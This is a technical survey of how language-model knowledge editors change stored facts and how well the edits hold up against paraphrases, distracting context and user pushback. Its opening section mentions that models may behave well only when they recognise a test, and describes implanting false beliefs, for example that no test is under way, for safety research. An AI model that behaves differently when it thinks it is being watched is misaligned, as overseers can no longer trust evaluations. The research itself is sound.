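# Robustness of weight editors compared with in-context and retrieval-based editing

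## Ways to change a fact in a language model, and how the change is tested

Knowledge editing means changing a language model's answer to a particular factual question without changing its other answers. A language model learns facts during training by predicting text from a very large collection of documents. It can therefore repeat errors in those documents, and it lacks facts that emerged after they were written. Correcting these problems by editing costs a small fraction of what retraining a large model from scratch would.

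The most common reason to edit a model is that a fact has changed. Yao, Wang and colleagues, in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the example of the US presidency. A model that answered "Donald Trump" needed an edit to answer "Joe Biden" when Biden took office. Other edits correct answers that were never right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, built a benchmark to test edits of this kind. They point out that earlier datasets do not check whether the model gave a wrong answer before the edit, so a good score on them is weak evidence that editing corrects errors.

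In AI safety research, the new fact is often intentionally false. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes implanting the false belief that no test is under way. Researchers also implant beliefs to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw or trait for others to study. Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if the fact were true.

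### The edit, and where a fact sits in a transformer

Most work on editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, giving (s, r, o\*). *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which the subject is Tim Cook, the relation is "works for", and the object changes from Apple to Amazon. The direct prompt is a short text that expresses the subject and relation, in this case "Tim Cook, who works for". It is used both to make the edit and for the basic test of whether the edit worked.

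An edit should affect more than that one string of words, but not everything. Yao and colleagues write the ideal result as a rule with two cases. If *f* is the model before the edit, *f*ₑ the model after it, and *y*ₑ the new answer, then

$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

"Which company employs Tim Cook?" is in scope, but "Who founded Microsoft?" is out of scope, so the model should answer it exactly as before. Yao and colleagues separately measure whether the model gets the consequences of an edit right, which is harder, and call this portability. For instance, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should also place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin.

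Explaining how the methods differ takes a little of the machinery. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer reads its prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and it revises that state layer by layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the revision for token *i* at layer *l* as

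$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which combines information from this token and the ones before it. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network of two matrices that processes each token's state separately. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model are largely responsible for recalling facts, and the closed-form editors described below build on that idea. Park and colleagues illustrate it with the Tim Cook prompt. At the token "Cook", the first MLP matrix produces a vector that identifies the subject. The second matrix maps this vector to one that contains information about Apple. Attention in later layers passes that information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Apple".

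The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas the context is the text the model is currently processing. A change to the weights therefore persists in every later conversation, while a sentence in the prompt has an effect only as long as it stays there. The context can also conflict with the weights. If an unedited model's prompt contains "Tim Cook works for Amazon", the context supports Amazon while the weights encode Apple. After a successful weight edit changes the employer to Amazon, a user who insists on Apple creates the opposite conflict.

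A model's answer can also show where a fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When the original model's answers agreed with these facts, they almost always cited the prompt as the source.

### The families of methods

*Closed-form weight editors* calculate a weight change by solving a least-squares problem. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the vector for "Tim Cook" leads to Amazon, while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. MEMIT extends the calculation to several layers and to hundreds or thousands of edits at once. AlphaEdit is a more recent method of this kind.

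*Meta-learned editors* use a second, smaller network, trained in advance to turn the gradient of a single example (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a more precise weight change. The main example is MEND. Meng and colleagues report that these editors take about a tenth of a second per edit, compared with two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model), but require hours to days of preparation.

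*Fine-tuning* is ordinary gradient training on text that contains the new fact. The text may be one sentence or a large collection. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, including news articles and textbook passages written as though the fact were true, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

*In-context editing* states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. IKE, the version that most comparisons include, also adds worked demonstrations to the prompt. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used 16 demonstrations per edit in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*.

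*Retrieval-based editing* keeps the edits in an external store and fetches one when a query appears to concern it. A scope gate, which can be a classifier, a retriever or a distance threshold, makes this decision. In SERAC, a classifier sends matching queries to a separate model together with the stored edit, and all other queries go to the original model. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two other designs. GRACE attaches an updatable codebook of edits to one layer of the model, and MeLLo splits a question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against the stored facts.

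Some researchers group these methods differently. Yao and colleagues group IKE with SERAC because IKE, like SERAC, retrieves from a memory of edits, which supplies its demonstrations. Ma and colleagues group MEND with SERAC because both need an additional module.

### Three ways to put an edit under stress

The direct prompt is an easy test, since the editor has usually used its exact wording to make the edit. Robustness tests make the prompt harder in one of three ways.

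A *paraphrase* is a prompt for the same fact in different words, such as "Which company employs Tim Cook?" Yao and colleagues note that the paraphrases in standard datasets often involve only minor changes of wording. Ma and colleagues made larger changes. In some tests, they used a language model to rewrite the direct prompt as a longer sentence with a blank somewhere in it. In others, they replaced the subject's name with a pronoun, so the model had to identify the subject from earlier text.

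A *distractor context* is text placed before the question that may bring back the old answer without contradicting the new one. In an example from Park and colleagues, the edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, and the prompt is "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone? Tim Cook, who works for". The word "iPhone" receives the most attention in the added text, and when the researchers decoded the hidden states layer by layer, they saw "Apple" gradually resurface. Ma and colleagues used a much longer distractor, roughly 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page, after removing the old answer.

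A *conflicting prompt* denies the new answer, asserts the old one or asks the model to doubt itself. Ma and colleagues wrote two such prompts. The first, adapted to the running example, begins, "Really? But I am pretty sure that Tim Cook works for Apple. Am I right?" It continues with a concession and an apology before asking for the answer, so the model has to contradict words that read like its own to give the new answer. The second is milder because it rejects the new answer without naming an alternative. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and, in a separate test, had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

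### Accuracy, reversion and locality

Accuracy is the share of outputs that give the new answer. Papers often call it reliability or efficacy on the direct prompt and generalization on paraphrases. Reversion is the share of outputs that give the old answer. Ma and colleagues compute both from generated text. For reversion, they discard whatever follows words like "not" or "instead of", so "Amazon, not Apple" does not count as a return to Apple. Other studies use different scoring rules, which can change whether the same edit passes.

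An edited model can abandon the new answer without reverting to the old one, so accuracy doesn't determine the reversion rate. Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, then had GPT-4 play a user who chatted with the edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model returned to the old answer. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer and settled on neither. An accuracy score would count both outcomes as failures, but only the first shows that the old fact is still recoverable.

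Locality is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit. Yao and colleagues measure it as the share of out-of-scope questions to which the edited and original models give the same answer. Tests that omit locality can make a crude method look excellent. When they fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on edits from the CounterFact dataset, accuracy was 99.9% on the direct prompt and 97.5% on paraphrases, but locality was 1.0% because the model had learned to give the new answer to almost any question.

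### CounterFact and zsRE

Much of this research takes its edits from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built. It has 21,919 records. Each record contains an edit triple and a direct prompt written as an unfinished statement, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of". It also has two paraphrases of that prompt, up to ten neighbourhood prompts, and some open-ended prompts for testing longer text. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects for which the old answer is correct. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, a neighbourhood prompt might be about the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris.

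The new answers in CounterFact are deliberately false. A model might already assign a high probability to a true update, so an editor could score well while changing little. Meng and colleagues therefore chose false answers that start with low scores relative to the true ones. Even so, before any editing, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in about 22% of cases.

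The second dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions instead of unfinished statements. Each item has a question, an answer to edit in, a rephrased question, and an unrelated question for testing locality. This locality test is less informative than CounterFact's because the unrelated question is chosen at random and is seldom close to the edited fact. For example, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but lowered its success rate on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%.

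CounterFact and zsRE probably make editing look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues found that an unedited Llama-2-7B-chat, given only the direct prompt, produced the old answer for 31.8% of CounterFact items and 20.9% of zsRE items. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the CounterFact figure to 57.0%. When the model never knew the old answer well, an edit has little to override and the model has little to revert to. The subjects also tend to be more obscure than those in ordinary question-answering datasets, and Ma and colleagues found that edits to facts about well-known subjects hold less often when the prompt is rephrased.

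These tests can compare how well each family of methods keeps the new answer under different kinds of stress, and there is reason to doubt that one family does best on all of them. When the new fact is in the prompt, the model can use its general ability to apply what it reads, which should help with new wordings, but it can apply a user's objection in the same way. A weight edit does not depend on a sentence in the context, though it may depend on the phrasing used to make it. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2024 and 2025 and use open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from Llama-2-7B to Llama 3.3 70B. It is uncertain how far their results apply to the strongest models of 2026.

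## Closed-form weight editors and their dependence on wording

A closed-form editor calculates its weight change from one phrasing of a fact, but users will ask about the fact in many ways. The editor's formula shows how much of the change applies to a differently worded question. ROME is the simplest case, and later closed-form editors build on it.

### How ROME writes a fact

ROME grew out of an experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer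 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention output.

Based on these results, ROME edits the second matrix, *W*, of one middle MLP layer. It treats *W* as a store of key-value pairs. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. If the columns of *K* are the keys of all stored facts and the columns of *V* are their values, then *WK* ≈ *V*. ROME adds a new pair in three steps.

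ROME first computes a key, *k*\*. The vector at "Cook" varies with the text before the name, so ROME has the model generate 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, places each one before "Tim Cook", and averages the resulting vectors to get *k*\*.

ROME then searches for the value, a vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Amazon" when *v*\* replaces the MLP's output at "Cook". The search uses the direct prompt preceded by random prefixes. The loss also penalises any change in how the model continues "Tim Cook is a", which helps preserve the model's other associations with him. The weights do not change during this search.

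Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that *k*\* leads to *v*\*:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. It measures how strongly each direction appears in the keys of ordinary text. Many matrices would map *k*\* exactly to *v*\*, and this formula gives the one that changes the stored keys' values least in squared error.

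### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT handles a batch by giving up the requirement that each new key lead exactly to its new value. As Park and colleagues write its objective, MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\|\hat W K_E - V_E\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2$$

The columns of *K*_E and *V*_E are the keys and values of the edits, and *K*₀ contains keys for facts that should stay as they are. The first term rewards fitting the edits, the second penalises disturbance, and λ sets the balance between them. This objective also has an exact solution, which *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives for each edited layer as

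$$\Delta = (V_E - WK_E)\,K_E^\top\,(C + K_E K_E^\top)^{-1}$$

where *C* again comes from the keys of existing knowledge.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME imposes memorisation as an equality constraint, whereas MEMIT requires it only approximately. Their method, EMMET, applies ROME's equality constraint to a batch of facts.

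AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge more strictly. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, describe how it works. From the keys of about 100,000 Wikipedia facts, the method finds the directions that those keys hardly use, and it builds a projector *P* that keeps only these directions. It then restricts the weight change to the form Δ*P*. Since *PK*₀ is approximately zero,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

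so the layer's outputs for the preserved facts barely move. AlphaEdit computes *P* once. Lyu and colleagues found that the keys of its own earlier edits increasingly overlap with the supposedly unused directions as edits accumulate, and their method, EvoEdit, updates the projector after each edit to prevent this.

All of these editors attach the fact to the subject's name, so each edit works in only one direction. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, note that MEMIT must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". An edit to the first statement therefore does not cover a question that names the company and asks for the person.

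### What a reworded question receives

Suppose that a different prompt produces the key *k* instead of *k*\* at the end of the subject's name. Multiplying ROME's edited matrix by *k* gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + g\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The term *Wk* is what the layer would have produced without the edit. The rest is the intended change multiplied by *g*. If the new prompt reproduces the original key, *g* is 1 and the full change is applied. If *g* is close to zero, the layer behaves almost as it did before the edit. The old association is still in the matrix because the edit adds to the matrix without erasing the association.

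An invented example with two-dimensional keys shows how easily *g* can fall. Let

$$C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad k = (1,\ 0)$$

The first direction is common in ordinary text, so *C*⁻¹ gives it little weight. The second is rare and gets sixteen times as much. The numerator of *g* is 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25, and the denominator is 0.25 × 1² + 4 × 0.5² = 1.25, so the reworded question receives 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 of the change. Without the covariance term, it would receive 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The two keys are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, but they differ mainly in the rare direction, where the formula puts most of the edit.

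That weighting helps protect unrelated facts because it discounts common directions, which different subjects are most likely to share. If *k* came from a question about some other executive, a small *g* would be the right result. But the formula receives only the vectors, so it gives the same *g* for a new wording about Tim Cook as for a different person whose key lies in the same place.

MEMIT depends on wording in the same way. When it edits one fact in one layer, its solution changes the output for the direct prompt by somewhat less than the full amount, and for a reworded question by *g* times the direct prompt's change. With many facts, the expression is longer because the edits also affect one another.

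A smaller *g* does not necessarily restore the old answer. The edited layer passes its output to the layers above, which determine the final probabilities. ROME usually makes the new answer much more probable than the old one, so the new answer can stay ahead even if some of the change is lost. In Meng and colleagues' original results on GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on direct prompts. On paraphrases, the average lead fell to 62.7 points, but the new answer was still ahead in 96.4% of cases. This second score records only which of the two answers is more probable, so it misses much of the weakening.

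### How far the key moves

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this drift in Llama-2 for 100 CounterFact facts. They compared the original keys with those from altered prompts, using the numerator of *g* as the similarity measure, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rewording the subject (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally brought the score below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text gave scores between 0.2 and 0.9.

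They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys lie close to those of CounterFact subjects. One of the closest matches for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists that ended with the word "Kobe". Enlarging *v*\* could give even a badly drifted key enough of the change, but the passage about Kobe Bryant would receive more of it too. Yan and colleagues express the problem as two bounds on similarity, which must stay above a minimum for every way of naming the subject and below a maximum for everything else. Existing keys often violate both bounds.

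In their behavioural tests, they made one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B and counted a success when the new answer was the most probable output. The table gives success rates in percent, with and without their proposed repair, REP (Robust Edit Pathway).

| Editor | Overall success on edits | Reworded prompt | Reworded subject | Shuffled subject | Long prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 89.8 |
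| ROME with REP | 100.0 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 28.7 | 91.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 32.0 | 94.3 |
| MEMIT with REP | 99.4 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 45.2 | 94.2 |
| EMMET | 99.7 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 16.5 | 83.0 |
| EMMET with REP | 99.8 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 42.5 | 88.6 |

The pattern fits the measurements of the keys. Unrelated prefixes move the key least and do the least damage, while shuffled names do the most. But shuffled names are a diagnostic rather than a realistic test. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a scrambled name no longer means the same thing, and an editor would arguably be right to ignore "\_ia Sloven". Reworded subjects are a fairer test, and ROME still succeeds on more than 60% of them even though their similarity is generally below 0.4. This again shows that an edit can work despite a substantial loss of gain.

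REP leaves the edit alone and corrects the key. It adds a small adapter just before the edited matrix, which computes

$$\hat k = f_{\text{gate}}(k)\,f_{\text{proj}}(k) + k$$

Yan and colleagues collect keys from various rewordings of the subject and train the projection to move them towards *k*\*. A second loss keeps *k*\* itself in place. The gate determines whether the correction is applied to each token. If its score is below a threshold, the key passes through unchanged, which protects other subjects.

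The figures with REP in the table come from rewordings that were not in the adapter's training data. For rewordings that were, ROME's success with reworded subjects was higher, at 88.0%. About half of the improvement therefore depends on anticipating how people will name the subject. REP lowered locality by at most 1.6 points, but it requires extra training and adds a module to the model. Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits, so its behaviour with hundreds of gates or subjects is not yet known.

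### Whether the covariance term is to blame

In the invented example, *C*⁻¹ caused most of the loss. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that the same thing happens in real models. They studied changing several facts about one subject together, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, which is harder than making a single edit. Their main baseline, MEMIT-Merge, finds one value vector that satisfies all the new facts for a subject. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it succeeded 99.2% of the time with the declarative prompts used for editing, but only 75.5% when the same facts came up in instructions to answer a question.

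To find out why, they measured two distances. The first is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the wording changes. For a single exact edit, this distance is |1 − *g*| times the size of the intended change. The second is a tolerance, which is how much random noise can be added to the value vector before the model stops reliably giving the new answer.

The keys were stable across statements, questions and instructions, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. But with the usual covariance term *C*, the average movement was 26.1, above the tolerance of 23.3 for several facts about one subject. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, reduced the movement to 17.4, within the tolerance. The effect was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the movement fell from 2.6 to 2.2 but still exceeded the tolerance of 1.7.

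These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying proof. At one step of the proof, Liu and colleagues assume that the shift in the key is unrelated to the edited key once *C*⁻¹ has reweighted both. If that were exactly true, rewording would not change the edit's contribution, and the movement they are trying to explain would not occur.

The findings also don't extend to every closed-form edit. For isolated facts, the tolerance was 92.9 on Qwen and 10.2 on Llama, far more than any movement measured. The covariance term may still reduce how much of an isolated edit takes effect, but the margin is usually large enough for the model to give the new answer.

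AlphaEdit probably depends on wording too. For a first edit, its formula replaces *C*⁻¹ with the projector *P* in the expression for *g*. If *P* kept only the rare direction in the invented example, the reworded question would get none of the change. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that the null-space projection has the same geometric weakness as the covariance term.

Their repair, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and optimises the value over eight phrasings of each relation. It raised success on instructed questions from MEMIT-Merge's 75.5% to 86.7% on Qwen, and from 75.1% to 87.3% on Llama. Locality fell by only about half a point on each model. Liu and colleagues attribute this small drop to the keys of different subjects already being almost perpendicular, so the covariance term has little effect on locality. Closely related subjects are an exception. After an edit stating that Elon Musk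 released the iPhone 16, models edited with RoSE and with MEMIT-Merge both credited the iPhone 11 to him or to Tesla.

### One key for every question about a subject

A large *g* can also cause trouble. In this kind of transformer, the state at "Cook" depends only on that word and the ones before it, so "Tim Cook, who works for" and "Tim Cook was born in the city of" produce the same key and both receive the full change. The layers above must then apply the new value to his employer and not to his birthplace.

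Models changed by closed-form weight editors often favour the inserted answer even when asked about a different property of the edited subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested this with MEMIT. The edited models gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72.9% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, 70.3% on Mistral-7B and 75.3% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. ROME's rates were somewhat lower, at 51% to 67%. When the question kept the relation but changed the subject, MEMIT's rates were only 18% to 21%, a few points above those of the unedited models.

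The editor was meant to learn "Tim Cook works for Amazon", but the rule "answer Amazon whenever Tim Cook comes up" satisfies its objective equally well. A paraphrase test cannot distinguish the two rules, because it only rewords a question about the same relation, and both rules give the right answer. ROME and MEMIT scored between 95% and 99% on paraphrases in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the wide tolerance of isolated edits to the model's tendency to produce the new answer whenever the subject appears. Some apparent robustness to rewording is therefore a failure to limit the edit to the intended relation.

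Part of the problem comes from how ROME and MEMIT search for the new value. They use a high learning rate, 0.5, and then shrink the result if it becomes too large. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors are far outside the range the model normally produces, and that lowering the rate to 0.01 brought them back into it. On Llama, this change alone outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that adds three sets of constraints against overfitting, on every measure in the comparison.

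A model that overfits in these tests can still use the edit in conversation. Ye and colleagues also asked the edited models multi-step questions in an ordinary chat format. In the running example, such a question might ask for the headquarters of Tim Cook's employer. A second language model graded the answers against the new fact, with grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100. ROME averaged 55.0 on Llama, 64.6 on Mistral and 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 for the unedited models. Most answers on Qwen received either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). In most of the correct answers, the model first recalled the edited fact and then reasoned from it step by step. Older tests don't allow this reasoning because they ask a model to complete a sentence immediately.

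### Text that brings back the old answer

Park and colleagues built the CHED benchmark from CounterFact to test edits when distracting text precedes the prompt. For each edit, they looked up entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They kept rare entities that were close in meaning to the original term, then had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of up to 20 words containing each one. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a sentence about FIBA, basketball's governing body, might precede the direct prompt. Other sentences name the subject or one of the answers. The benchmark covers 21,782 edits and has over 600,000 such sentences.

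Under its strict scoring, the model continues the prompt for up to 50 tokens, and the output must contain the new answer without mentioning the old one. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits with each method. General ability is the average of five tests, including commonsense questions and code generation. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | No context | Text related to the old answer | Text naming the old answer | Paraphrases | Locality | General ability |
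|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 34.8 | 47.6 |

For MEMIT, one sentence that never mentions the old answer costs 18 points, and one that names it halves the success rate. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with MEMIT falling from 86.5% to 71.0% and 50.5%. (Park and colleagues left MEND and IKE out of their main comparison because both scored at most 1% under this rule.)

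These contexts are deliberately difficult. When Park and colleagues built sentences from common related words instead of rare ones, MEMIT's success fell only to 88.0%. Under the scoring rule, an output also fails if it gives the new answer but mentions the old one later, which is more likely when the old answer is already in the prompt. The outputs outside the 46.4% therefore did not necessarily all revert to the old answer.

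Drifting keys are probably only part of the explanation. Attention can also carry a word from the context to the end of the prompt without relying on the edited matrix. The unedited model produced the new, false answer 1.3% of the time without context and 40.1% of the time when the preceding sentence contained that answer. A sentence containing the old answer can likewise make the old answer more likely, and the old association, which remains after a weight edit, reinforces this effect. A single related phrase is enough to cause it, since shortening the context from a full sentence to a phrase, such as from a sentence about Magic Johnson to just his name, changed success rates by only about 0.4 points on average.

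EMMET resists these contexts much better, but it leaves the model hardly usable. The model's general ability falls from 49.9% to 7.4%, and its score on commonsense questions from 74.5% to 0.9%. This is probably because fitting many edits exactly, including some with very similar keys, requires large changes to the weights. In Yan and colleagues' tests of single edits, EMMET did little damage but was no more robust than ROME. On Mistral, it also destroyed most of the model's general ability and was only slightly more robust than MEMIT to text related to the old answer.

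An edit's success also depends on who appears to have written the distractor. Park and colleagues compared plain text, which the model continues as if it were its own, with the chat format, in which the distractor is part of the user's message. For this comparison they examined only the first 10 tokens of output, which makes the scores higher than those in the table. With text related to the old answer, MEMIT's success fell from 86.5% in plain text to 73.9% in the user's turn. They suspect that training models to respond to users makes them give too much weight to what users mention. The chat format itself may cause some of the drop, since success with random, unrelated contexts also fell, from 92.4% to 87.4%. But that drop is smaller, so the format alone doesn't seem to explain the result for related text.

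CoRE (Context Robust Editing) modifies MEMIT's search for the new value in two ways. MEMIT's own prefixes start with common words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE instead builds prefixes from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, so the search already has to overcome the old answer. It also adds a penalty for hidden states that differ from one prefix to another:

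$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the hidden state with prefix *i*, the first sum runs over *L* layers, and *D* is the length of each state. Without such a penalty, the search can find a value that works for each training prefix by relying on that prefix's particular features.

When text related to the old answer preceded the prompt, the new prefixes alone raised MEMIT's success on Llama from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. When the text named the old answer, the prefixes added 3.4 points and the penalty another 5.6. CoRE did not reduce locality or general ability on Llama compared with MEMIT, although both methods leave locality about 13 points below the unedited model's. On Mistral, general ability was half a point lower than with MEMIT. After CoRE's edits, the model paid less attention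 to words related to the old answer and more to words related to the new one, which suggests that it had not simply learned to ignore the context.

The improvement is smaller when nothing in the prompt distracts the model. On zsRE, CoRE's accuracy was 50.0% on direct prompts and 46.0% on paraphrases, compared with 48.7% and 44.6% for MEMIT. CoRE also trains on prefixes that contain the old answer, which gives it an advantage on the test that includes that answer. It still fails that test in nearly 45% of cases on Llama and 37% on Mistral.

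## Meta-learned editors and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and meta-learned editors start from a gradient instead of a closed-form solution. A gradient computed from one sentence reflects that sentence's wording. To make the edit carry over to other wordings, MEND adjusts the gradient, while most fine-tuning methods alter the training text or the loss.

### How MEND adjusts a gradient

When a weight matrix *W* receives the vector *u* at one token, training computes a second vector, δ, which gives how fast the loss changes with each number in the output *Wu*. The gradient for *W* is the outer product δ*u*ᵀ, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is δᵢ*u*ⱼ.

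Mitchell, Lin and colleagues built MEND on this structure in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). A *d* × *d* matrix has *d*² entries, and *d* is about 10,000 in some large models. Even a linear network that took in the full gradient and produced an outer product would need 2*d*³ parameters, or about two trillion. The vectors *u* and δ together contain only 2*d* numbers, so MEND works on them instead.

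To make an edit, MEND runs the model on the direct prompt and the new answer and records *u* and δ at each token. A small editor network takes each pair and returns an adjusted pair, *ũ* and δ̃. The new weights are

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde\delta_i\,\tilde u_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over tokens and α is a learned step size for each layer. In GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues edit the MLP matrices of the last three layers this way. The editor network initially returns its input unchanged, so its training starts from ordinary fine-tuning. This turned out to matter a lot. On distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, a random starting point lowered edit success from 86% to 27%.

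Each training step for the editor network uses an edit, a paraphrase of it (*x*′, *y*′) and an unrelated input *x*_loc. MEND applies the edit using the original wording, then computes

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y'\mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term rewards the new answer on the paraphrase. The second penalises any change in the model's output on the unrelated input, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This loss updates only the editor network. The language model returns to its original weights before the next example.

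### What MEND learns about wording

Suppose a reworded question produces the vector *u*′ at some token. If the edit came from a single token, the matrix's output there changes by

$$-\alpha\,(\tilde u^\top u')\,\tilde\delta$$

The product *ũ*ᵀ*u*′ therefore plays the same role as the gain *g* in ROME. One step of plain fine-tuning uses *u* in place of *ũ*, and ROME uses *C*⁻¹*k*\*. MEND instead learns from examples which features of a prompt should trigger the change.

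Its success with new wordings therefore depends on those examples. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues used zsRE, with paraphrases produced by back-translation (translating a question into another language and back). For text generation, the "paraphrase" was the same passage with up to half of its tokens cut from the beginning. Neither kind of example covers a user who refers to the subject with a pronoun or raises the fact midway through a conversation, so the editor network has to extrapolate in those cases. It also has to extrapolate to kinds of edits that its dataset leaves out.

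That limit is an inference from the training procedure. The main results don't measure how serious it is, because the test edits resemble the training edits. On those tests, MEND did well for its time. Averaged over direct prompts and paraphrases, it succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-J, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. On T5-XL, a question-answering model with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 88% and 58%.

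MEND draws the unrelated inputs for training at random, so training rarely penalises the editor network for changing the model's answers to inputs close to the edited one. In one example, Mitchell and colleagues edited a small T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and the model then also named him as vice president.

Later researchers found MEND less effective on newer models and with larger numbers of edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) reports that on decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, MEND preserved unrelated answers about as well as other methods but was much worse at making edits and generalising them. The comparison involved many edits at once, which was not the main use Mitchell and colleagues had designed MEND for. In their own tests, its success rate had already fallen from 98% with one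 edit to 67% with 125 simultaneous edits.

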